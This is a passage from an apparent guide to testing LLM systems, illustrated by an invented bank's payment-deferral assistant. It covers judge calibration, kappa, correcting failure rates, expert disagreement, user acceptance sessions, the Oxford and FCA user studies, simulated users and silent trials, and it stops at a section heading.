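A grader can apply a rubric correctly and still miss a dangerous error. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took AI answers to questions from three medical benchmarks and had a model insert one error, such as a wrong dose, into each answer. They then graded both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the errors and judged in 80 per cent of their reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet on all three benchmarks, the most common result was the same score for both versions.

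One of the benchmarks was HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. When Farrow and colleagues regraded some of its answers with two other models, ties were still the most common result, which suggests that the ties came more from the rubrics than from the graders. Criteria that named a specific fact caught more errors than general ones about accuracy, but nobody can write a criterion in advance for every possible error, such as every wrong dose.

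Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim in an answer against search results. Among 380 pairs with tied scores, the check caught about 78 per cent of the inserted errors. It also flagged claims in 55 per cent of the original answers, but nobody verified how many of these flags were correct. The bank might get fewer false alarms by checking claims against its own policy and the customer's file, which are more reliable than a web search.

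### Calibrating a judge

To calibrate an automated judge, at least two experts first grade the same sample of answers without seeing each other's grades or the judge's. They settle their differences by a rule they agreed on in advance. The judge then grades the same sample, and the testers measure how well it agrees with the experts. The testers read the answers where the judge and the experts disagree, revise the judge's instructions or pass mark, and repeat the comparison. Finally, they test the revised judge on answers that were not used in the revisions.

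Simple percentage agreement can make a judge look better than it is when most answers are good. Suppose the bank's experts fail 10 drafts out of 100, and the judge also fails 10, but only four of them are the same. The judge and the experts agree on 88 drafts, but a judge that passed every draft would agree with the experts on 90.

Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) gives the formula:

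κ = (Pr(a) − Pr(e)) / (1 − Pr(e))

Pr(a) is the observed agreement and Pr(e) is the agreement expected by chance. Both graders pass 90 per cent of drafts, so by chance they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and both fail 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Pr(e) is the sum, 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that passes everything.

Kappa can also understate agreement when failures are very rare, because chance agreement is then so high that a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. For this reason, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) reports a second measure alongside kappa. The bank should at least report the counts, which in this example are six missed failures and six false alarms.

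Testers need a separate figure for judge-expert agreement on each criterion, as *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends. An overall figure can hide weak agreement on some criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested LLM judges on AI replies to users with signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the clinicians' consensus. On single criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

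Evidence on revising the judge's prompt is mixed. When Granqvist and colleagues added examples graded by experts, the judge's alignment with the experts' majority vote rose from 0.80 to 0.86. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) added five graded examples to an open model's prompt, which helped on some tasks but lowered agreement with physicians from 76 to 67 per cent on another. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters through further training, worked better. Physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task were enough to raise agreement on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. The resulting judge is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, so patient data can stay there.

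If the judge gives a numerical score, the bank also has to choose a pass mark. A higher pass mark catches more faulty drafts but fails more good ones. In testing, a false alarm takes up five minutes of a credit officer's time, so it makes sense to be strict about errors that could lead the bank to wrongly refuse help to a customer in difficulty.

### When experts disagree

Calibration treats experts' grades as the truth, although experts often disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians judged whether an AI answer met a criterion, and found disagreement in 22.5 per cent of them. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in grades, so removing the harshest graders would reduce disagreement very little. The odds of disagreement were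 about two and a half times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Giving graders the full file should therefore reduce disagreement, but most of it will remain because missing context explained only about 3 per cent of the variation.

Agreement among experts can be far worse. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists grade 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the criterion, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is usually the minimum acceptable. They disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm. Through interviews, the researchers traced the disagreements to differences in clinical philosophy, such as whether to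 put safety first or to keep the person engaged. Averaging a 1 and a 5 in such a case gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist would consider correct.

A better rubric can sometimes resolve disagreement between expert reviewers. In *VERA-MH* (2026), practising clinicians trained on its rubric reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 when rating the safety of simulated mental health conversations. The rubric's designers had narrowed the questions and arranged them in a fixed flow. Granqvist and colleagues' five experts agreed fairly well on completeness but poorly on scope, where one expert marked one of 30 answers as below target and another marked 13.

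At the bank, two credit officers might disagree about whether a refusal letter should mention free debt advice. The manager responsible for the policy has to decide and put the answer in the rubric, because more grading will not settle the disagreement. Both the officers and the automated judge can then apply it.

### Correcting the failure rate

Even a well-calibrated judge gives a biased failure rate. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty drafts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good drafts that it passes. If the true failure rate is θ, the judge flags faulty drafts at the rate θ × sensitivity and good ones at the rate (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity). Adding the two and solving for θ gives:

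true failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. Suppose the bank's judge has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, and flags 9.5 per cent of drafts. The true failure rate is (0.095 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 6 per cent. Out of 2,000 drafts, the judge flags 190, of which 96 are faulty and 94 are good. It misses another 24 faulty ones.

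The 6 per cent is uncertain because the bank has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample. If experts measured them on 50 faulty and 200 good drafts, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 10 per cent. Most of the uncertainty comes from specificity, since the great majority of drafts are good. With 1,000 good drafts instead of 200, the interval narrows to about 4 to 9 per cent.

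At a failure rate of 6 per cent, experts would need to grade more than 800 random drafts to find 50 faulty ones. The bank could use those grades alone to estimate the failure rate at between about 4 and 8 per cent, so it would not need the judge for a single estimate. The judge saves work only if the bank reuses the calibration, for example to retest the assistant after each change to its prompt.

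However, reusing a calibration is risky because the judge's error rates may change. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of good and bad answers changes, provided that those rates stay the same. If a new model makes just as many errors but writes more persuasively, the judge's sensitivity might fall to 50 per cent. The judge would then flag 7.7 per cent of drafts, which the old calibration would convert to a failure rate of 3.6 per cent. The bank would think that the new model had cut errors by 40 per cent, although the true error rate had not changed.

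Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of failure in real data. One judge graded two models' answers to the same biology questions. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the formula, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Sharing a calibration between models can even make the worse model look better with high apparent confidence, so experts should grade a fresh sample whenever the model changes. A small denominator also magnifies errors. At 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the estimate by ten percentage points.

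### How often judges pass bad answers

*CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, June 2026) tested four automated judges on 142 AI answers about rare medical cases. Two licensed physicians and two senior clinical interns had given every answer a failing score on at least one part of a rubric. Each judge received the full case, the rubric, the complete answer and the correct diagnosis. The table shows how many answers each judge passed, excluding a few for which it returned no valid score.

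| Judge | Bad answers scored | Passed | Share passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 138 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 142 | 126 | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 80 | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 | 47.9% |

HuatuoGPT, the only judge model specialised in medicine, did worst. GPT-4o-mini's performance varied widely by criterion. It passed only 15.5 per cent of wrong diagnoses, which it could compare with the correct one, but it passed 97 per cent of the answers that experts had failed for poor reasoning about alternative diagnoses. Because every answer in the set was bad, the test could not measure how often the judges fail good ones.

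All four judges were small or older models, so these rates are a poor guide to what a bank or hospital would get from a judge today. Newer judges do better, though not reliably. Buckley and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 with physicians on five clinical grading tasks. On three of the tasks, the best of these models agreed with physicians at least as often as physicians agreed with each other, but no model did so on all five. On one set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, Gemini matched the physicians' score in 68 per cent of cases, GPT-5 in 30 per cent and Claude in 28 per cent, so a deployer that picked its judge by general reputation could easily have chosen badly.

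Afrasyab tested a situation much like the missing deferral history. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and asked whether the AI's answer allowed for the missing information. Four judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) passed between 66 and 84 per cent of 50 sampled answers, while two independent clinicians passed 52 and 70 per cent. Thirty-one answers passed all four judges, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those. The sample was small, and some deletions cut a word in half or left a question that the AI could still answer. Even so, the result casts doubt on whether a judge will notice missing context.

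GPT-5.5 also seemed to favour its own answers. As the sole judge, it rated 14 per cent of them overconfident, while the other three judges rated 30 per cent overconfident. Part of the difference was due to GPT-5.5's leniency with every model. Buckley and colleagues looked for the same bias in their three judges and found no systematic sign of it. Using a judge from a different provider is still a simple precaution.

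### Virgin Money's test

Virgin Money, a UK bank, used an LLM judge to test an AI assistant for its staff. According to PwC's *Virgin Money's testing GenAI transformation* (2025), the team tested 1,464 of the assistant's outputs over five weeks, and better prompting raised its accuracy from 40 to 85 per cent. PwC, a consultancy, advised the bank and sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

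According to PwC's *Testing the untestable*, the team combined the judge with human testers and statistical tests. Nidhi Agarwal, the bank's chief model risk officer, said that about 60 per cent of answers were wrong when staff asked questions without pointing the assistant to specific documents, and that the error rate was far lower when they did. Some hallucinations exceeded the bank's risk tolerance, so it added controls. It also planned to train users, which makes sense if accuracy depends so heavily on how they write prompts.

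Neither account reports how often the judge agreed with the human testers, which makes the two accuracy figures hard to interpret. If all the grading had been done by a judge that caught 80 per cent of wrong outputs and passed 95 per cent of correct ones, reported accuracies of 40 and 85 per cent would mean true accuracies of about 27 and 87 per cent. The improvement would then be larger than PwC reports, though with a different judge it could be smaller.

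### What to leave to a judge

The strongest argument for automated judges is that they can grade every run of every case overnight without tiring. When Granqvist and colleagues showed their experts five answers a second time, the experts gave the same label 82 per cent of the time. The judges' labels also vary between runs, but most of the newer judges were quite consistent over three runs, and the testers could take the majority label.

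Judges can also match people closely on narrow questions. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed with trained annotators on 95 per cent of 3,864 rubric items, although this figure is not corrected for chance and covers answers from only one model. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 between judges and experts across ten studies. Agreement depends on the task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured work such as extracting facts, and 0.64 to 0.79 for summaries and reports.

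Critics reply that judges can be consistently wrong. A judge may have learned from much the same text as the system it grades, so it can miss the same mistakes. Payzun and colleagues use the term "agreement illusion" for cases where several judges miss the same error and their consensus looks like confirmation. Adding judges may not help much. In the psychosis study, the majority vote did no better than the best single judge, whose kappa was 0.75.

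Agreement among judges is especially weak evidence when the rules don't cover the question. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three language models with three examiners on 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. The models agreed with each other more than the examiners did, but almost all of the gap came from three answers on a point the regulations did not address. The examiners' disagreement on those answers may have been more informative than the models' consensus, because it showed that a rule was needed.

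A general model used as a judge also lacks local information, such as the fact that the bank's specialist team rejects referrals without a reason code, unless a tester has put it in the rubric. Developers who keep adjusting the assistant until its letters pass the judge's checks may also end up with letters that meet the judge's criteria better than the customer's needs.

The bank could reasonably use code for dates, amounts and the twelve-month rule, and a calibrated judge for questions such as whether the letter states that interest continues. Credit officers would grade every draft the judge flags and every refusal to a customer in financial difficulty. They would also need to grade a random sample of the drafts the judge passes, since the 24 faulty drafts in the earlier example are all in that group.

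## What testing with real users reveals about missing context

The credit officers who grade the invented bank's draft letters know the deferral policy and have the complete customer file open. The people who depend on the finished letters usually have neither. A customer who has just lost a job may read the letter once, on a phone, and may or may not then budget for the extra interest. Tests with such people can expose failures that expert graders and LLM judges tend to miss because they already have the missing context.

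### How a user acceptance session works

In a user acceptance session, someone who will use the system does a realistic task with it while a tester records what happens. The deferral assistant has three groups of users. Credit officers check the drafts, the specialist team receives the referrals, and customers read the letters. The project team will probably learn more from a new joiner, or from an officer who would rather not use the assistant, than from the enthusiastic officers it will be tempted to recruit. It also needs customers who are in financial difficulty and customers who find official letters hard to read, since a confusing letter could harm them most.

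In a scripted task, the tester gives every officer the same file and asks for a decision. This makes results comparable and guarantees that a difficult case comes up, such as an earlier deferral recorded in a scanned letter. In free use, officers work through a batch of requests in their own way, which can reveal problems that nobody thought to script. Starting with free use makes sense because a script shows officers which facts the testers consider important.

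Past requests make the best test material because they contain the odd abbreviations and missing pages of real files. If privacy rules prevent the bank from using them as they are, it can disguise them, but a careless disguise may remove the detail that causes the fault. If the bank replaces each date with a random one, for example, the gap between a customer's two requests might grow from seven months to fifteen, and the limit of one deferral in twelve months would no longer apply. Moving every date in a file by the same number of days preserves the gap. Retyping scanned letters as clean text would hide the lookup's failure to fetch scans.

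The tester records the user's exact words, the passages the lookup fetched, the draft, every change the officer makes and the time taken. With a customer, the tester can take the letter away and ask when the next payment is due and what the payment break will cost. Testers should also avoid helping, because if one points out where the deferral history is, the bank won't learn that officers cannot find it.

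### From a defect to a permanent test case

The team then sorts the defects into classes so that each defect goes to someone who can recognise a correct answer. The table gives an invented example of each class.

| What happened in the session | Class | Possible fix | Permanent test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The draft quoted a monthly payment that changed last year | Wrong fact | Fetch the current account record | Code compares the amount with the record |
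| The draft granted a second deferral within twelve months | Missing local rule | Block approvals until the software finds the deferral history | The same request, with the scanned letter in the file |
| A customer thought that interest stops during the break | Wrong audience | State the extra cost in pounds | A required statement of the cost, and a new test with readers |
| The specialist team returned a referral that had no reason code | Unusable in the workflow | Add a compulsory field to the form | Code checks for a valid reason code |

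These classes describe what the user encountered, but may not show what caused it. The assistant can break the twelve-month rule because the prompt omits the rule, because the lookup missed the earlier letter, or because the model did not use either one. A developer checks the prompt saved from the session and reruns the case several times to see how often the fault returns. If the prompt contained the earlier letter, a better lookup will not help. The team also needs to rate each defect's severity, because every class can include trivial and harmful defects.

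The permanent test case should keep the user's own words. Suppose a customer wrote "can i skip a few months, lost my job". If a developer rewrites this as "The customer requests a three-month deferral following redundancy", the test includes a length the customer never gave and no longer shows whether the assistant would ask for it. Adding a near copy with a different correct answer also helps, such as the same message from a customer with no earlier deferral. Without it, a fix that makes the assistant refuse everyone who writes informally would pass.

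Wrong-audience defects are the hardest to turn into automated tests. Code or an LLM judge can confirm that the letter states the cost, but the bank needs new readers to find out whether people understand it, because the customers from the first session already know the answer.

### Why automated tests miss these defects

Test writers normally decide which facts matter and include them, producing cases in a form that few users would. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's unsorted concern and a well-formed test case the "preformulation gap". A benchmark of complete cases leaves out the stage at which the patient fails to mention a warning sign, and the damage may already have happened by the time the case is complete. Doctors handle this stage by asking questions, but a model can get full marks on complete cases without showing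 that it would ask them.

The paper's demonstration checks whether models ask the key questions first, correct a patient's unsafe plans and leave a usable handover for a clinician. A bank could score similar behaviour automatically, provided its test cases start from incomplete messages. The bank still has to know what customers tend to leave out, which it can learn from sessions and past requests.

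An automated test also ends when the system answers, so it cannot detect when a reader misunderstands the answer or chooses the wrong suggestion out of three.

Artificial test formats can lower a system's score as well as raise it. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave five models medical situations both as exam-style questions and as messages written in the style of a patient. The models were right in 63.6 per cent of the exam-style trials and 70.1 per cent of the patient-style ones. No real patients took part, so the study offers little evidence about what users would leave out. But it does show that a deployer can't correct for an artificial format by subtracting a standard allowance from test scores.

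### The Oxford study of medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere measured how much worse a system can perform with real users than in tests without them. Their randomised study gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios to deal with as if they were at home. One scenario described a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice.

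Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses between August and October 2024.

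The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios, with no user involved. The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Somewhere in the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the user's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

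The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used a language model. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time on average, while participants chose it about 43 per cent of the time and did no better with a model than without one.

On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the final answer. Users' failure to pass on the model's suggestions was therefore at least as damaging as their failure to give it the facts. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 per cent were correct. Users chose among them little better than chance, since 38.7 per cent of the conditions in their final answers were correct.

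The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and in nine of those the user never supplied it. One person given a gallstones scenario did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two people given the same brain haemorrhage scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

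The models themselves caused some of the failures. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In another, it recommended both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in the UK, a clear case of missing local context.

The gap in the table probably overstates the loss somewhat. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model that listed more conditions when it answered alone had more chances to be right. This does not explain why the control group did better, since the researchers scored all participants the same way.

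The result applies only partly to the invented bank. Its software fetches the account record, so the assistant depends less on what the customer remembers to say. But only the customer knows whether they are starting a new job next month, and they still have to understand the letter.

### Evidence from other trials and newer models

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, ran a separate randomised trial in which members of the public decided what care they needed before and after using a tool. The share of correct decisions was 54.8 per cent before using a language model and 54.2 per cent after, but it rose from 53.2 to 64.5 per cent with a good symptom-assessment app. This may be because such apps typically ask users a series of questions, so users do not have to guess what is relevant. If so, a form that asks for the date of the last deferral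 may help the bank more than a better model would.

All three models in the Oxford study are now old. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that newer ones would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers writes that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. A direct repeat of the experiment with current models and real users would be better evidence than this summary in a popular article, but none appears to exist yet.

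*The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, a registry entry from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, describes a completed experiment with 6,360 people that compares a DeepSeek model with an ordinary search engine. The university does not appear to have published the results.

Current models may well ask better questions than GPT-4o did in 2024. A deployer that expects this to solve the problem can test that expectation fairly cheaply. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, although the doctors' and researchers' time would have cost far more.

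### Simulated users

Many testers prefer to have a second language model play the user, because it can hold thousands of conversations overnight. Bean and colleagues also tried this. They gave GPT-4o a scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in total.

The simulated patients did better than the real participants, choosing the right course of action 57.3 per cent of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time. They also varied much less. The researchers ran ten conversations for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. In 26 of those combinations, the simulated patients' choices of action were either all correct or all wrong, so ten such conversations reveal little more than one.

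A simulation could still be useful if it showed which scenarios real people find hard. To check this, the researchers fitted a line predicting real users' accuracy on each scenario from simulated users' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real users did too, on average. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three models, with margins of error almost as large as the slopes or larger. For naming conditions, the slopes were close to zero or negative. With only ten scenarios per model, the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship, but a team relying on these simulated patients to find the difficult scenarios would have done little better than guessing.

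*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found a similar result in customer service, using far more simulators. It had 451 people play the customer on 165 tasks from τ-bench, the benchmark that also supplied the Princeton reliability study's airline tasks, and compared their behaviour with that of 31 language models in the same role. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated customers also gave more favourable feedback. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers, so a deployer cannot count on the next model release to solve the problem.

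Training may be part of the cause. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which models trained to follow instructions simulated people poorly because their messages were predictable, cooperative and well structured. These qualities suit an assistant but not a simulated customer who is supposed to forget the deferral in the spring.

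Simulated users are still worth running before a session with people. They can find crude faults, such as an assistant that loses track of a long conversation, and save the participants' time for subtler ones. The bank could make them more demanding by giving them real customers' opening messages and telling them to withhold certain facts. But the bank would choose those facts, so the simulation would again cover only the omissions that somebody had thought of. A pass rate from simulated users should not count towards an acceptance criterion about customers unless the bank has compared it with results from real customers.

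### The FCA's pilots of consumer guidance

FCA staff tested language-model text on a much larger group of people. *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) reports two pilots, both with models that are now old. The note is research and contains no guidance for firms on how to test.

In the first pilot, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote simple definitions and examples for 241 financial and economic terms. Two FCA staff with relevant expertise rated each set. Depending on the model and prompt, 82 to 96 per cent of accuracy ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The best definitions suited readers aged nine or ten, compared with 14 to 16 for the originals.

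One definition of "contracting in" lacked context because it did not mention that the term concerns pensions. Other definitions suited the wrong audience. The prompt had asked for language that an eight-year-old in the UK would understand, and the models responded with piggy banks, lemonade stands and money that grows like fruit. One described an annuity as a birthday cake spread over time, which an adult would have to translate back into money. Ahmed and colleagues note in the annexes that asking only for an eight-year-old's reading level did not remove the childish images.

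The automated scores for readability and for similarity to the original definition could not replace the staff ratings, because neither had a meaningful relationship with the overall rating. Similarity rose slightly with accuracy, but the raters had also seen the original definitions. In 21 cases, the expert raters gave high marks to a definition that the readability formula scored as harder to read than the original, which suggests that they valued technical precision more than ease of reading. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that only a test with consumers can truly measure how readable a text is.

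The second pilot was such a test. The researchers asked 9,305 UK adults to choose a savings account for an invented person who could save £200 a month, did not need the money for a year and wanted the best interest rate. The right choice was a regular saver account. One group read a page of questions and answers written by people, a second had the same page plus a chatbot, and a third had only the chatbot. The chatbot displayed answers a language model had written in advance, and participants could pick from three follow-up questions but could not type their own.

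| Result | Question-and-answer page | Chatbot only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the right account | 49% | 37% |
| Average score on five questions about the accounts | 85% | 83% |
| Understood the personal savings allowance | 75% | 69% |

Adding the chatbot to the page made no significant difference to the choice of account. People with only the chatbot did much worse at choosing, although they answered the comprehension questions almost as well. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone designing an acceptance session, because a team that had tested the chatbot with a quiz would have seen a score of 83 per cent and might have released it. At the bank, customers may be able to repeat that interest continues during a payment break and still choose a longer break than they can afford. The tester should therefore also give them a budget and ask them to decide.

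Comprehension fell most for the personal savings allowance, the amount of interest a person can earn tax-free. The researchers suspect this was because the model wrote the term without capital letters or its abbreviation, PSA, so readers may not have recognised it later. An expert checking the text for accuracy would have little reason to object to that wording.

Low use explains part of the poor result. About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened the chatbot, so they saw no guidance. But even those who opened it and clicked on at least one follow-up question chose correctly only 40 per cent of the time. The experiment changed the wording and the presentation together, so it cannot show which change made the results worse. A live chatbot that answers users' own questions might do better or worse.

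People who had seen the chatbot were nevertheless more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions. A satisfaction survey at the end of a session could therefore favour the version that leads to worse decisions.

If the researchers had tested only the chatbot, without a comparison group, they could not have known whether 37 per cent was a poor result or simply reflected a difficult task. The bank can make the same comparison by giving half of its test readers its current letter.

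### Defects that scientists found at NASA

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at a public agency with publicly available user findings. Three scientific experts, working with researchers from the University of Minnesota and NASA's Langley Research Center, asked a retrieval-augmented generation system questions about their own papers. The team sorted the errors in 68 answers into 20 patterns in seven categories. The errors included made-up citations, invented technical terms and failures to combine information from several documents. Ten other scientists then tried the system on their own papers. The tests were for research, not to decide whether to release the system, but the procedure closely resembles an acceptance session.

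One expert asked the system how a team had tested an array of microphones before putting it into use. The answer described a test in which only eight of 185 microphones had problems. The expert judged this accurate but incomplete, because it omitted the main initial test, from which the team had learned most of its lessons. The system's developer also noticed that important information was missing, but only the expert saw that the answer got the sequence of tests wrong. Without knowing about the sequence error, a developer might ask the model to write more instead of checking how the system handles dates.

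The scientists easily noticed incorrect and incomplete answers without help. The list of error patterns seemed to help them find errors they had overlooked, particularly subtle hallucinations and faulty citations. A bank could let its officers comment freely before giving them a checklist, so that the list adds to their own observations without replacing them.

Authors checking answers about their own papers catch more errors than most users would. But ordinary users can expose other problems. Virgin Money's staff got far more wrong answers when they did not point the assistant to specific documents. Someone writing test questions might have missed this by always naming the document.

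### Small samples and willing testers

Ten testers are likely to find a common defect but likely to miss a rare one. If a problem affects one user in ten, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent testers will encounter it. If it affects one user in a hundred, the chance is just under 10 per cent. Having each tester try 20 cases helps find faults that depend on the case, but helps much less with faults that depend on the person, such as those triggered by a user's habit of leaving out dates.

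Small sessions are even less reliable for comparing two versions. The FCA's researchers calculated that they needed about 3,300 people in each group to detect a difference of 3.8 percentage points reliably. With ten readers per group, the gap between 49 and 37 per cent would be about one person. A bank can use a small session to find defects, but if it includes a percentage from that session in its sign-off, it should show how uncertain the figure is.

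Volunteers may also be more willing or able than the people who will use the system. In the FCA's trial, people who opened the chatbot made better choices than those who did not. The guidance may have helped them, or they may already have been more interested in savings. The trial also excluded anyone on a phone or tablet for technical reasons. The Oxford study required participants to use the model at least once per scenario. A bank that tells every tester to open the assistant will likewise not find out that a quarter of users would ignore it.

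People given a scenario are not in pain or short of money either. Bean and colleagues note that their participants did not feel the urgency and stress of real symptoms. A real patient might describe a headache more vividly than someone reading about one, or might be too frightened to describe it well, so it is hard to say which way this skews the result.

Officers who know that the project team is watching will probably read the drafts more carefully than usual. If they spend four minutes on each draft in the session but their normal workload allows only forty seconds, the results won't show how well they review drafts on the job. The bank can reduce this difference by giving officers their usual workload, mixing faulty drafts with good ones and not telling them how many faulty drafts to expect.

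## Silent trials, pilots and staged release

Even when officers in a test session handle a normal workload, the project team has chosen their cases and no customer acts on the letters. The next step is to run the assistant on requests as they arrive while limiting the harm it can do. The bank can start with a silent trial, move on to a pilot with a few officers, and then release the assistant in stages, giving it a growing share of requests and stopping if the results exceed limits set in advance.

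| | Silent trial | Pilot | Staged release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What goes in | All live requests, with the drafts hidden | Live requests that a few officers handle | A growing share of live requests |
| What the bank compares | Drafts with officers' unaided decisions | Decisions, time and complaints with those of officers who lack the assistant | Results at each stage with the limits, and with requests not yet included |
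| What ends it | A number of cases or a date, fixed in advance | The same, or a serious error | Full use, or a breach of a limit |
| What it cannot show | How officers and customers react | Rare errors, and how other teams will behave | Harm that appears only after the last stage |

### Running silently on live cases

*Artificial intelligence in context*, an article on local testing of medical AI, lists several uses for silent trials besides measuring accuracy. A hospital can check whether the system is practical to run, choose the score at which it should raise an alert, and test its connections to other software.

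At the invented bank, officers would keep deciding all 2,000 requests a month without seeing the assistant's drafts. Suppose the assistant and the officers disagree on 160 of them. A senior credit officer reviews both decisions in a common format that hides which is which, and finds the assistant wrong in 100 cases, the officer wrong in 40, and both decisions defensible in 20. The assistant's error rate is therefore at least 5 per cent and the officers' at least 2 per cent. Both rates could be higher, because the assistant and the officer may have missed the same earlier deferral, so the reviewer also has to check a random sample of the requests they agreed on. The officers' error rate also gives the bank a baseline for the assistant's.

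The trial should last long enough to collect enough of the rarest important cases. If 100 requests a month come from customers with an earlier deferral, the bank needs three months to collect 300 of them. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The model predicted how long children with heart conditions would stay in hospital, and the researchers compared its predictions for 1,052 admissions with the actual stays without showing the predictions to clinicians.

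Live cases can expose a failure that earlier tests missed. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its accuracy is given as an AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, where no infant's treatment depended on it. The researchers found that the distribution of the infants' ages and of the affected side had changed, as had the image format. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent trial data.

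A format change could affect the bank just as easily. If a contractor starts scanning customers' letters at a lower resolution, the lookup may stop finding earlier deferrals even though every saved test case still passes.

*High Time for Pathology AI* points out that silent use cannot directly show whether a system reduces staff workload or changes staff decisions. Silent use also works badly for some language-model applications. The deferral assistant starts work when a request arrives, so the bank can run it silently. But an assistant that waits for staff to type a question, as Virgin Money's did, has no input unless somebody uses it. A silent chatbot also cannot ask a customer for a missing fact and receive an answer.

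### The Epic sepsis model

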